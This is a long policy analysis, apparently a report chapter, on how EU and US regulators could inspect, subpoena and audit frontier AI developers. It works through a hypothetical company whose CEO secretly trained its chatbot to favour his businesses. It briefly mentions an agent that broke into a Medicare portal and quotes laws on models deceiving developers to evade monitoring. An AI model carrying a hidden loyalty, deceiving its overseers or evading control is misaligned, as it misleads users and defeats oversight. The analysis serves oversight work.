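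*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Brundage and colleagues, comes closer to addressing the problem of a dishonest developer. It proposes giving private auditors deep access to confidential information. It also proposes four levels of assurance, the highest of which involves continuous checks designed to withstand deception. But a company with something to hide could refuse the audit unless a law required it. The draft SAFE AI Act in the US Congress would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

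Developers can reasonably object to inspections because their training methods are among their most valuable trade secrets, and an inspector who copies the records takes away a good deal of know-how. EU law requires officials to keep such material confidential, and competition inspectors have long handled secrets of this kind. Leaks are still possible, but that risk is a better reason to limit what inspectors copy than to keep them off the premises.

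The security of the weights is a more serious concern. Thieves would have good reason to target a copy on an official's laptop, and a sudden visit gives security staff little time to check who has arrived. Inspectors rarely need such a copy. They can compute a hash of the weights on the company's own machines and take away only the hash. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) suggested physical safeguards such as secure on-site facilities for auditors who need to examine a model's internals. The company then controls the machines, so officials have to accept some risk that it will deceive them.

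Nuclear inspections involve a similar conflict between access and security. Under the Additional Protocol, an agreement that many countries have with the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspectors can visit certain places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already at the site. The country can arrange "managed access" to protect sensitive information, provided that the inspectors can still do their job. An AI regulator could agree on identity checks, escorts and secure rooms with every large developer in advance, leaving only the date open. Developers would then find it harder to use security as an excuse to delay entry.

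### Administrative searches in the United States

An American law on inspecting AI developers would have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches and protects businesses as well as homes. Three Supreme Court cases set most of the limits.

In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), a federal workplace safety inspector wanted to enter the working areas of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant, and the court agreed with him. However, the government did not need the evidence required for a criminal search. A judge could issue a warrant if the agency had chosen the business under a neutral general plan. The court also said that agencies could get warrants without telling the business, so inspections could still be unannounced.

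In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police inspected a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant and found stolen vehicle parts. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the search because vehicle dismantling was a closely regulated business. A warrantless inspection of such a business is reasonable if the government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry, warrantless inspections are necessary to the regulatory scheme, and the law limits inspectors' discretion enough to substitute for a warrant.

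The court read that exception narrowly in *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). It struck down a city ordinance that required hotels to show police their guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before complying. The court said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. If police feared that a hotel would tamper with its register, they could guard the register until the hearing.

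Frontier AI would probably not soon become the fifth industry open to inspection without a warrant. The other four had detailed regulation behind them, and federal regulation of AI developers is thin. Supporters of adding AI could point out that the court called hotels harmless in themselves, while the government describes advanced AI as a security risk. Congress could avoid the argument by requiring warrants. An agency could then inspect large developers under a published plan, or one developer because of a tip, and a judge could approve the visit in secret. Officials would have to do some paperwork and perhaps wait a day. The idea of guarding a hotel register also suggests that a law could let officials secure an AI company's records at once while the company contests their right to read them.

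### Evidence that surprise matters

People who want unannounced inspections often cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It usually inspects American drug factories without warning, but foreign factories have often had weeks of notice. An official at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, was concerned that factories could use the notice to correct problems before inspectors arrived, according to *Frequency and Quality of Foreign FDA Inspections*, an article in a drug manufacturing newsletter.

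The FDA tried short-notice inspections in India in 2014 and 2015. *Congressional Scrutiny on FDA's Foreign Inspection Program puts Pressure on Agency* reports that the trial uncovered significant problems but that the agency discontinued it. The journalist Katherine Eban wrote in *Bottle of Lies* (2019) that the share of inspections with the most serious result rose by almost 60%. The trial had no comparison group, so some of that rise could have come from which factories the FDA chose or how its inspectors worked.

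The FDA began a better test in March 2022. According to GAO, it plans about 250 unannounced and 250 preannounced inspections in India and China. "Unannounced" means at most 72 hours' notice, and sometimes less than one hour, while preannounced factories get at least eight weeks. By May 2024 the FDA had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced, and its officials expected the final evaluation to take several more years. The FDA sends two investigators on each unannounced visit for safety reasons, while most of its inspections have traditionally had one. If preannounced visits still have only one, a higher count of problems on unannounced visits might come from the second investigator rather than the shorter notice.

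In May 2025, without waiting for the results, the FDA said it would expand unannounced inspections abroad (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). The FDA said that it found serious deficiencies more than twice as often abroad as at home, even though foreign firms had advance warning. Because this comparison is between different factories, it cannot show the effect of the warning. GAO, however, had found similar levels of deficiencies at home and abroad, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *FDA & Foreign Mfg Inspections*.

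The best experiment on whether unannounced inspections find more failures found no effect. Ehlers and colleagues, in *Unannounced versus announced hospital surveys* (2017), randomly assigned 12 Danish hospitals to unannounced visits and 11 to announced ones. Inspectors checked 113 indicators of good practice. They found failures less often on the unannounced visits, by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

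Pollution data, however, show that some polluters or local officials planned around scheduled air monitoring. Many American air monitors take a reading only once every six days, on a public schedule. Zou's *Unwatched Pollution* (2021) used satellite measurements to compare days with and without a reading, and found that particle pollution was slightly lower, by about 1.6%, on monitored days.

These results are compatible if surprise helps mainly when people can quickly change what inspectors see. A hospital cannot easily retrain its nurses for a visit, and most hospitals are not trying to hide anything. A factory can postpone some of its emissions by a day. The example company can delete a data file in a minute, so surprise should matter much more there than at a hospital, although nobody has measured this at an AI developer.

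The FDA's records also suggest that inspections prompted by specific concerns find serious problems more often. In 2021 the pandemic had stopped most routine inspections, so a larger share of the remaining inspections responded to specific concerns. That year, 30% of inspections received the most serious classification, compared with 13% in 2019. GAO reported that this shift in the mix of inspections may explain the increase.

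### A visit to the example company

Suppose a losing bidder complains that the example company's chatbot keeps recommending the same rival. Article 14(4) lets the AI Office obtain product samples under a cover identity, so officials can open customer accounts in invented names and swap the bidders' names. If the chatbot still recommends the same firm each time, the office has reasonable grounds for suspicion, obtained without the company's help or knowledge.

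If the engineers work in the Union, officials should go to the post-training team first. They hand over the data retention order, ask the company to suspend automatic deletion, and copy the list of training runs and who started each one. One run used a data file with a suspicious number of bid comparisons. The run's record links that file to the model on sale, which gives officials two of the three traces. They then question the engineer who started the run.

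Officials are less certain to find the messages. They can search work accounts and probably phones that staff use for work, but Article 75a does not let them enter private homes, which EU competition law allows with a judge's approval. If the chief executive gave his instructions in person, or through an app that deletes messages after a day, there may be nothing to copy. The engineers' answers would then be the only evidence of who ordered the change.

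If the four engineers work in California and the company has only a sales office in Dublin, officials can enter that office and demand the same records. An employee in Dublin may need a colleague in California to grant access to the training system. The engineers would hear about the request within the hour. Officials would learn most if they already knew the file's name, because they could ask for it at once and note how long the company took to produce it.

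## Subpoenas, compelled reports and proposed federal powers in the United States

If the example company's engineers work in California, American officials can obtain their records more directly than the AI Office can through a sales office in Dublin. No federal law yet gives an agency general power over frontier models, so officials would have to use a power that Congress created for another purpose, such as consumer protection or the supply of war materials.

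### How an administrative subpoena works

Administrative subpoenas are those that government agencies issue themselves, usually without asking a judge first. A typical subpoena goes through up to four steps:

1. The agency serves the subpoena, which describes the material it wants and sets a date.
2. The company's lawyers negotiate with the agency's staff over the scope, the deadline and the search terms. Most disputes end here.
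3. If the company still refuses, the agency asks a federal court to enforce the subpoena, and the company puts its objections to the judge.
4. If the company disobeys the judge's order, the judge can hold it in contempt, which can mean daily fines for the company or jail for the people responsible.

A company can usually refuse to comply until the judge rules without paying anything for the delay, which can last for years with appeals. Under the EU's Article 91, by contrast, the Commission can fine a company for the refusal itself.

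Judges usually enforce subpoenas, however. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered salt producers to stop restricting competition and then demanded detailed reports to check that they had obeyed. The Supreme Court upheld the demand, ruling that an agency may require information if it has legal authority for its inquiry, the demand is definite enough, and the information is reasonably relevant. The Court compared agencies to grand juries, which can investigate simply because they want assurance that nobody is breaking the law.

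This standard suits covert model behaviour because an official can meet it before having any evidence. But under its first condition, an agency can demand records about a hidden loyalty only if the loyalty might break a law that the agency enforces, and CAISI, the government's main tester of frontier models, does not enforce any laws.

### Burden, privilege and trade secrets

A company can object that a demand is too burdensome, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court said that some burden is normal and that the company must show a serious disruption to its business. The size of an AI developer's records alone is not enough. In a copyright lawsuit by news organisations, a federal judge in January 2026 upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. Private lawsuits have their own disclosure rules, but the order suggests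 that judges will not find a request for a few thousand training records excessive.

Attorney–client privilege protects confidential requests for legal advice, but not the underlying facts or communications that further a crime or fraud. A chief executive can't make an instruction to an engineer privileged by copying in a lawyer.

American companies have no right against self-incrimination. In *Braswell v. United States* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an employee who keeps a company's records must produce them even if the records incriminate the employee. A company must also answer written questions through somebody who can do so without incriminating themselves. So an American agency can make the example company answer the question about its chief executive's motive, which the company could decline to answer in Europe under *Orkem*. The four engineers do have the right as individuals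 and can refuse to testify.

Trade secrecy affects how a company hands over information more than whether it has to. Federal employees who leak trade secrets commit a crime, and a judge can add conditions to the disclosure, such as requiring officials to read source code in a secure room.

### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces federal consumer protection and competition law, and its powers fit the example company best. Section 5 of the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive practices. Under FTC policy, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. Selling a chatbot as a neutral adviser while training it to favour the chief executive's businesses probably meets that definition. The FTC would not have to show significant harm, which is the hardest part to prove under the AI Act's ban on manipulation. A ministry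 is an unusual "consumer", but the same chatbot also advises private customers.

One of the FTC's two main ways to demand information is the civil investigative demand, a form of subpoena. The FTC can issue one when it has reason to believe that someone may hold material relevant to a possible violation. The recipient may have to produce documents, written answers, physical items or sworn testimony. Recipients need not be suspects, so the FTC could send a demand to a cloud company or a single engineer, neither of whom Article 91 covers. A recipient has at most 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand.

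The other tool, an order under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, requires a company to write a special report. The FTC does not have to suspect wrongdoing to issue one, and it mostly uses these orders to study whole industries. The statutory penalty for ignoring an order is only a few hundred dollars a day, so a court order is the stronger threat.

The FTC has used both civil investigative demands and section 6(b) orders on AI developers. In a 20-page civil investigative demand published by the press in July 2023, it asked OpenAI how the company trained its models and what it did about false statements they generated about people. That November the FTC adopted a ten-year resolution that made it easier for staff to issue such demands in cases involving AI. In January 2024 it sent section 6(b) orders to five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, about partnerships between AI developers and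 cloud providers. In September 2025 it sent orders to seven companies about companion chatbots and their effects on children.

A question to OpenAI about how it trains its models is close to the one officials would need to ask about a concealed loyalty, although none of these demands concerned one. The FTC has less power to act on the answers than to demand them. It generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive practice, and normally seeks an order that the company must obey for many years. It has sometimes required companies to delete models, as it did in 2021 with Everalbum, a photo app that had misled users about facial recognition.

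### State attorneys general

Every state has a consumer protection law, and most let the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, demand documents during an investigation. Attorneys general can usually do this when they believe somebody may have broken that law. The Texas attorney general sent civil investigative demands to Meta and Character.AI in August 2025 over chatbots that presented themselves as mental health tools. California's attorney general opened an investigation of xAI in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok chatbot.

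A Missouri case from July 2025 comes closer to involving a hidden loyalty. The attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Donald Trump low when asked to compare recent presidents on antisemitism. He wanted internal documents about whether the companies had deliberately shaped such answers. A similar letter would be a sensible start with the example company. But the complaint concerned an opinion that a politician disliked, and a company might change its model's answers just to end an investigation.

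Courts can block some demands for information. In *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025), a federal appeals court kept in place an order blocking a Texas demand for a media organisation's records, because the demand was probably retaliation for the organisation's reporting. An AI company that could show that a demand was similarly retaliatory might not have to hand over anything, so an official with a real suspicion should document the repeated tests that led to it.

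### Congressional subpoenas

Congressional committees can subpoena documents and witnesses for a legislative purpose. Several AI safety bills are pending, so questions about concealed behaviour would easily meet that requirement. Many House committee chairs can issue subpoenas on their own, while Senate committees usually need a vote or the minority's agreement. Committees do not consider themselves bound by attorney–client privilege.

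In February 2023, the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed five large technology companies, including Microsoft and Alphabet, about content moderation. In March 2025, its chair, Jim Jordan, sent letters rather than subpoenas to 16 companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, asking whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought subpoenas for the board of the chipmaker Nvidia were likely, and expected many more once Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027.

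Enforcing a congressional subpoena is slow and political. Refusing to comply can be a crime, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and a civil suit may outlast the Congress that brought it. Committees also have few staff who could interpret a training record. They are better at questioning a chief executive under oath, when lying would be a crime. The example company's chief executive would face a hard choice if a member asked whether anyone had trained the model to favour him.

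### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, passed in 1950 as the Korean War began, lets the president direct private industry for national defence, for example by requiring companies to fill government orders first. In February 2026 the Defense Department threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its models without restrictions that the company wanted to keep.

Section 705 supports those powers with one of the broadest information powers in federal law. The president can obtain reports, require companies to keep records, take sworn testimony and inspect books, premises and property. The information must be necessary or appropriate for administering or enforcing the act. Officials must first define the purpose of the inquiry and check that no other agency has adequate data. Anyone who wilfully refuses risks up to a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. Constitutional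 limits on searches of premises still apply.

President Biden relied on this act in Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect continuing reports from companies that were developing, or planned to develop, very capable "dual-use" models. Until the department set its own technical thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Companies had to report:

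- their training activities and how they protected them from theft
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they protected those
- the results of adversarial safety tests.

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. In January 2024 the White House said it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers to report information, including their safety test results. In September the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule that would require companies to report quarterly and answer follow-up questions. It expected no more than about 15 companies to meet the thresholds.

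President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The department had not finished the rule, and the regular reporting ended without any public account of what officials had learned. The episode shows that the government could make developers report within a few months of an order, but it gives little evidence of whether the reports were accurate or useful. Even honest reports would have omitted the example company's secret, because its safety team does not know it.

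Critics, including several Republican politicians, argued that Biden had used a law on war production to regulate a civilian industry. Defenders replied that the government needs to know what an industry can do before it can plan for defence, and that the order asked only for information. Their argument is fairly good for reports on computing clusters and dangerous capabilities. It is weaker for questions about slanted advice on public contracts, which have less connection to defence unless the contracts are the defence ministry's.

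Revoking the order did not change section 705, so a president could issue a similar order if the act is still in force. Most of the act was due to lapse on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed it. An official who wanted to use section 705 in December 2026 would have to rely on either a later renewal or a sentence in section 705 that extends the power for two years after the act ends. But another section lists the provisions that survive, and section 705 is not among them, so a developer would have a good reason to challenge a demand based on that sentence in court.

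### The three federal bills

Three bills before Congress would replace these existing powers with ones designed for frontier AI. Hashim and colleagues write that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills differ in who examines the developer and what happens before release.

| | FRONTIER Act, as revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
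|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Sen. Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Reps. Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Rep. Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
| Who examines the developer | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standard | Government approval of each advanced model | Models must meet government safety standards |

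All three bills would give someone regular access, and none seems to rely on subpoenas. A general subpoena power does not appear in Hashim and colleagues' comparison, the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act, or the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of FRONTIER's July version.

The July version of FRONTIER shows in the most detail how this could work. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and put most duties on richer developers. A "very large" developer would be one that had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The example company, with turnover of €5 billion a year, would easily pass the revenue test and might well pass the spending test.

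Each very large developer would have to hire a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department and give it access to unredacted materials, records and assessments at any time. If the verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce. A developer that broke these rules would face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single year-long refusal could cost $365 million, far more than the €150 million cap on the EU's fine for the example company.

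Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the developer would choose and pay its own verifier, which is a weakness. To counter this, the bill would require the department to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified turn out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a fix that the developer did not carry out. This would give verifiers a reason to look for problems, but only those the bill covers.

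It covers catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that one incident involving a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. A rigged comparison of bids falls far below that threshold, so a verifier who found the engineers' file would have no duty to refer it. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, fits slightly better because it includes "unauthorized" modification of model weights. But the chief executive authorised the alteration. His lawyers would argue that it was therefore not "unauthorized", and the department would have to reply that he broke the company's own approval rules.

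Under the July text, the Secretary could suspend a model's development, internal use or release for an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewal only on a fresh finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. Large developers would have a year from enactment to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor to check compliance with it.

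Supporters favored relying on private verifiers because technology changes faster than law. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which promotes independent verification, wanted "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Critics doubted that the government could keep up. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* predicted an "unprepared, underpowered office" and pointed out that the new regulator could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. That is a serious flaw if developers learn to build equally capable models with less computing.

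Schiff announced his MONITOR bill on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require a licence for each advanced model, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. The regulator could withhold approval until a company produces a document, so it would not have to win a court case to see it. Delay would then cost the developer money, whereas delay in answering a subpoena mostly slows the agency. In September, Schiff supported a legal requirement for truly independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

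**SAFE.** The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) proposes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Developers would be liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Because the chief executive ordered the alteration, it was intended, and a losing bidder would probably have to sue under other law. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's capabilities grow and require human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three. They say its biggest problem is that most measures would take 18 months to start, although the emergency power would start almost immediately.

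The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce their bills in the next one. Only the SAFE AI Act has a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who led the July version of FRONTIER with Trahan, has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

In the meantime, the White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Auditors hired at the government's urging may see a good deal, but if no statute guarantees their access, a developer with something to hide can limit it.

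### Government evaluators inside companies

A subpoena comes after someone suspects a problem, whereas the SAFE AI Act would place evaluators at the company to test each model before the developer used it internally or released it. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in internal use, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

American regulators already keep staff inside some companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has resident inspectors at every operating nuclear plant, and normally moves them within seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long stationed examiners at the largest ones.

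Experience at Wells Fargo should temper expectations. While examiners worked on site, the bank's employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for. The regulator's own review in 2017 found that examiners had known by January 2010 of 700 whistleblower complaints about staff gaming sales targets, but found no evidence that they had looked into them in depth. Thousands of employees took part in that misconduct, whereas only five people at the example company know the secret.

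How much an evaluator could find there depends on which systems they can open. An evaluator who receives only finished models would have the same trouble as the auditing teams described earlier. With a read-only account on the training system, an evaluator could notice a training run that lacked an approval and ask about it informally, without a formal request that would warn the chief executive. The chief executive could also wait until the evaluators had finished testing and then have the engineers make the alteration. To prevent this, the company would have to register a hash of every version it serves, including small updates, and evaluators would have to check that the hashes match.

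Developers have reason to worry about leaks, since an evaluator who moves to a competitor takes a lot of knowledge along. A less obvious danger is that a model could have a hidden loyalty to the government itself. Officials who work inside a company and can delay its models are well placed to ask for favours. Independent verifiers reduce that danger but again raise the question of who pays them. A law could use both officials and independent verifiers, and let each group see the other's findings.

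### The dispute over state laws

Federal pre-emption means federal law overrides state law on the same subject. Developers have wanted it because they sell the same model in every state and would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. Opponents fear that Congress will override strong state laws and replace them with a weak federal law, or with nothing.

An attempt to block state AI laws without replacing them with federal rules failed in July 2025, when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself.

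Obernolte and Trahan then tried to trade pre-emption for federal safety rules. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It provided for audits by licensed verifiers and penalties of $1 million per violation. Both sides criticised it. Industry critics complained of an "aggressive auditing regime", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, said in a report carried by ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed on frontier AI safety but thought its sweeping pre-emption made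 it harmful overall.

The July version of FRONTIER narrowed the clause so that states could not impose new substantive duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, audits or incident reports. The Foundation for American Innovation, which supported the bill, described this as giving federal law precedence over new state laws while generally leaving states free to regulate how people deploy and use AI. Trahan's summary, however, named the existing California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. The word "new" might have led to years of litigation over whether those laws survived.

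The clause preserved generally applicable laws, so an attorney general investigating the example company could still have demanded records under a consumer protection statute. But it would have affected state audit and reporting duties, which can produce information even when no one suspects a problem.

By autumn support had moved away from pre-emption. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding federal standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER and feared it could prevent stronger regulation later. None of the three bills before Congress in December would override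 stronger state laws. Maloy, the Republican sponsor of the SAFE AI Act, says this leaves Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards, an argument that may appeal to conservatives who distrust Washington more than they distrust AI companies.

### A subpoena to the example company

If a losing bidder complains to the FTC and agency staff confirm the bias by running the same name swap from ordinary accounts, the staff have much more than *Morton Salt* requires.

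The FTC sends the company a civil investigative demand for a list of every post-training run behind the model on sale, the data files used in each run, and all communications about any instruction to change how the model treats a particular person or business. The third request covers the chief executive's messages without naming him or the engineers. A European court might find such a broad request too vague, but an American judge would probably enforce it, perhaps after limiting the dates.

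The search could also help the FTC. In a large American investigation, a company usually hires an outside law firm, which collects email and chat records from the company's servers and has reviewers read them. Those lawyers don't know about the loyalty, and they risk their careers if they hide a document that the FTC has demanded. The five people who know about the loyalty can't easily control what the reviewers see, but they can tell the lawyers that the engineers' team has nothing relevant, and the lawyers may believe them.

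Companies could also delete records. Anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one they only expect, faces up to 20 years in prison. Unlike an EU fine, this penalty applies to the chief executive personally. It is less effective for messages that disappeared before the executive expected any investigation. Since January 2024, the FTC's standard instructions have made clear that companies must preserve chats in disappearing-message apps, but this doesn't help with messages deleted before the duty to preserve begins.

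A working copy of the model is harder to get than the company's records. The FTC's rules cover electronically stored data, which is broad enough to include model weights, but courts have not settled whether an agency may demand a frontier model's weights this way. The company would argue that the weights are its most valuable secret and that the FTC could answer its question from the records with less risk. A judge might well refuse the demand for the weights, at least until the FTC had read the records.

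The weights alone would also be of limited use to the FTC. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. That fits on a portable disk, but to run the model the FTC would need suitable software and at least 11 chips, even if each had 192 gigabytes of memory. A subpoena requires a company to hand over what it has, but does not clearly oblige it to build an interface, switch off its logging or keep engineers available to help officials test the model. Article 92 and its implementing regulation address all of these in some way. Realistically, the FTC would negotiate for its experts to test the model on the company's machines, with the risk that the company substitutes a different model.

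The FTC could manage without a working copy of the model in this company's case. The name swap has already shown the bias, and the three traces would show where it came from and who ordered it. Tests on a copy would mainly help establish how often the model favoured the chief executive and how many customers it misled.

If the messages are gone, the FTC can summon the engineers, but it has to know which ones, and it would have to get their names from the training record or from somebody inside the company. The engineers would probably refuse to incriminate themselves. With the Attorney General's approval, the FTC can then order one of them to testify in return for a guarantee that prosecutors won't use the testimony against that engineer. The EU's AI Act doesn't let the AI Office offer a comparable guarantee.

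## State reporting and audit duties in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have laws that require frontier developers to report at fixed times or after certain events, whether or not anyone suspects them of wrongdoing. The FTC, by contrast, can send a demand only after an official has thought of a question to ask.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025). It took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment replacing its text in March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly,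 Public Act 104-0538). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and reuse much of California's wording.

### What developers must disclose

A frontier developer is one that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The example company easily passes the revenue test. Companies that only build products on somebody else's model are not frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. So a firm selling procurement software built on another company's model would have no duty to report that the model seemed biased.

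Large developers must write, publish and follow a safety framework on catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes by insiders and how they manage risk from models they use internally. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" these topics. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" them, which gives New York slightly better grounds to reject a vague framework.

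Developers must also publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarise their catastrophic-risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The example company would presumably not list "favouring the chief executive" among the intended uses. "Uses" most naturally means what customers do with a model, though an attorney general could still call the omission a defect.

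Every three months, large developers send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries could cover agents like the one that broke into the Medicare portal, but they give the state the company's conclusions without the logs behind them.

Incident reports are short. They give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description.

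| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incident reports also go to the attorney general |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
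| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Within 72 hours of learning enough for a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
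| State's first summary of incidents | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only against large developers. Smaller frontier developers have some of the same duties but face no such penalty for ignoring them. Even $3 million is small compared with the €150 million that the example company could owe in Europe.

New York and Illinois also require large developers to file an ownership statement. A privately held company must name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or has held one in the past five years. This helps auditors look for a hidden loyalty, because they do much better when they have a specific name to test. However, the statement does not list other firms in which the developer's chief executive has an interest.

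None of the three acts lets an agency enter premises, test a model or demand the records behind a report. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies power to verify their claims. It also says California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The incident information matters more for concealment, since even good evaluators can't do much with a report that contains little detail.

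### The ban on false statements

All three states forbid frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own framework. The ban is not limited to published documents, so it should cover the confidential summaries too. The ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances.

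The example company's safety team might state in good faith, but wrongly, that every change to a model's weights goes through its approval process. Whether the company has a defence depends on whose good faith counts. American courts usually attribute a senior officer's knowledge to the company, so if a senior officer knew the statement was false, the attorney general could argue that the company knew too, even though the safety team did not.

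The attorney general could also use a separate rule that penalises a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. This rule has no good-faith exception and applies even if no harm results. If the framework requires approval for every change to the weights and the engineers skipped it, the company has broken the law. Its lawyers therefore have a reason to draft the framework loosely, for example by letting senior staff authorise exceptions, so that the chief executive could say he had authorised one.

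The ban is harder to apply to a false claim that the chatbot gives neutral advice, unless the claim concerns catastrophic risk or the framework. Ordinary consumer protection law covers such a claim better.

### Catastrophic risks and critical safety incidents

The three laws use nearly identical definitions. A catastrophic risk must be foreseeable and material, and the thresholds are those of the FRONTIER bill: more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident to which the model materially contributes. A fall in the value of shares does not count. In that incident, the model must also be doing at least one of these:

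- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a loyalty that a federal agency had lawfully ordered, however much damage that loyalty could do.

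A developer must report a critical safety incident, which means one of the following:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of model weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

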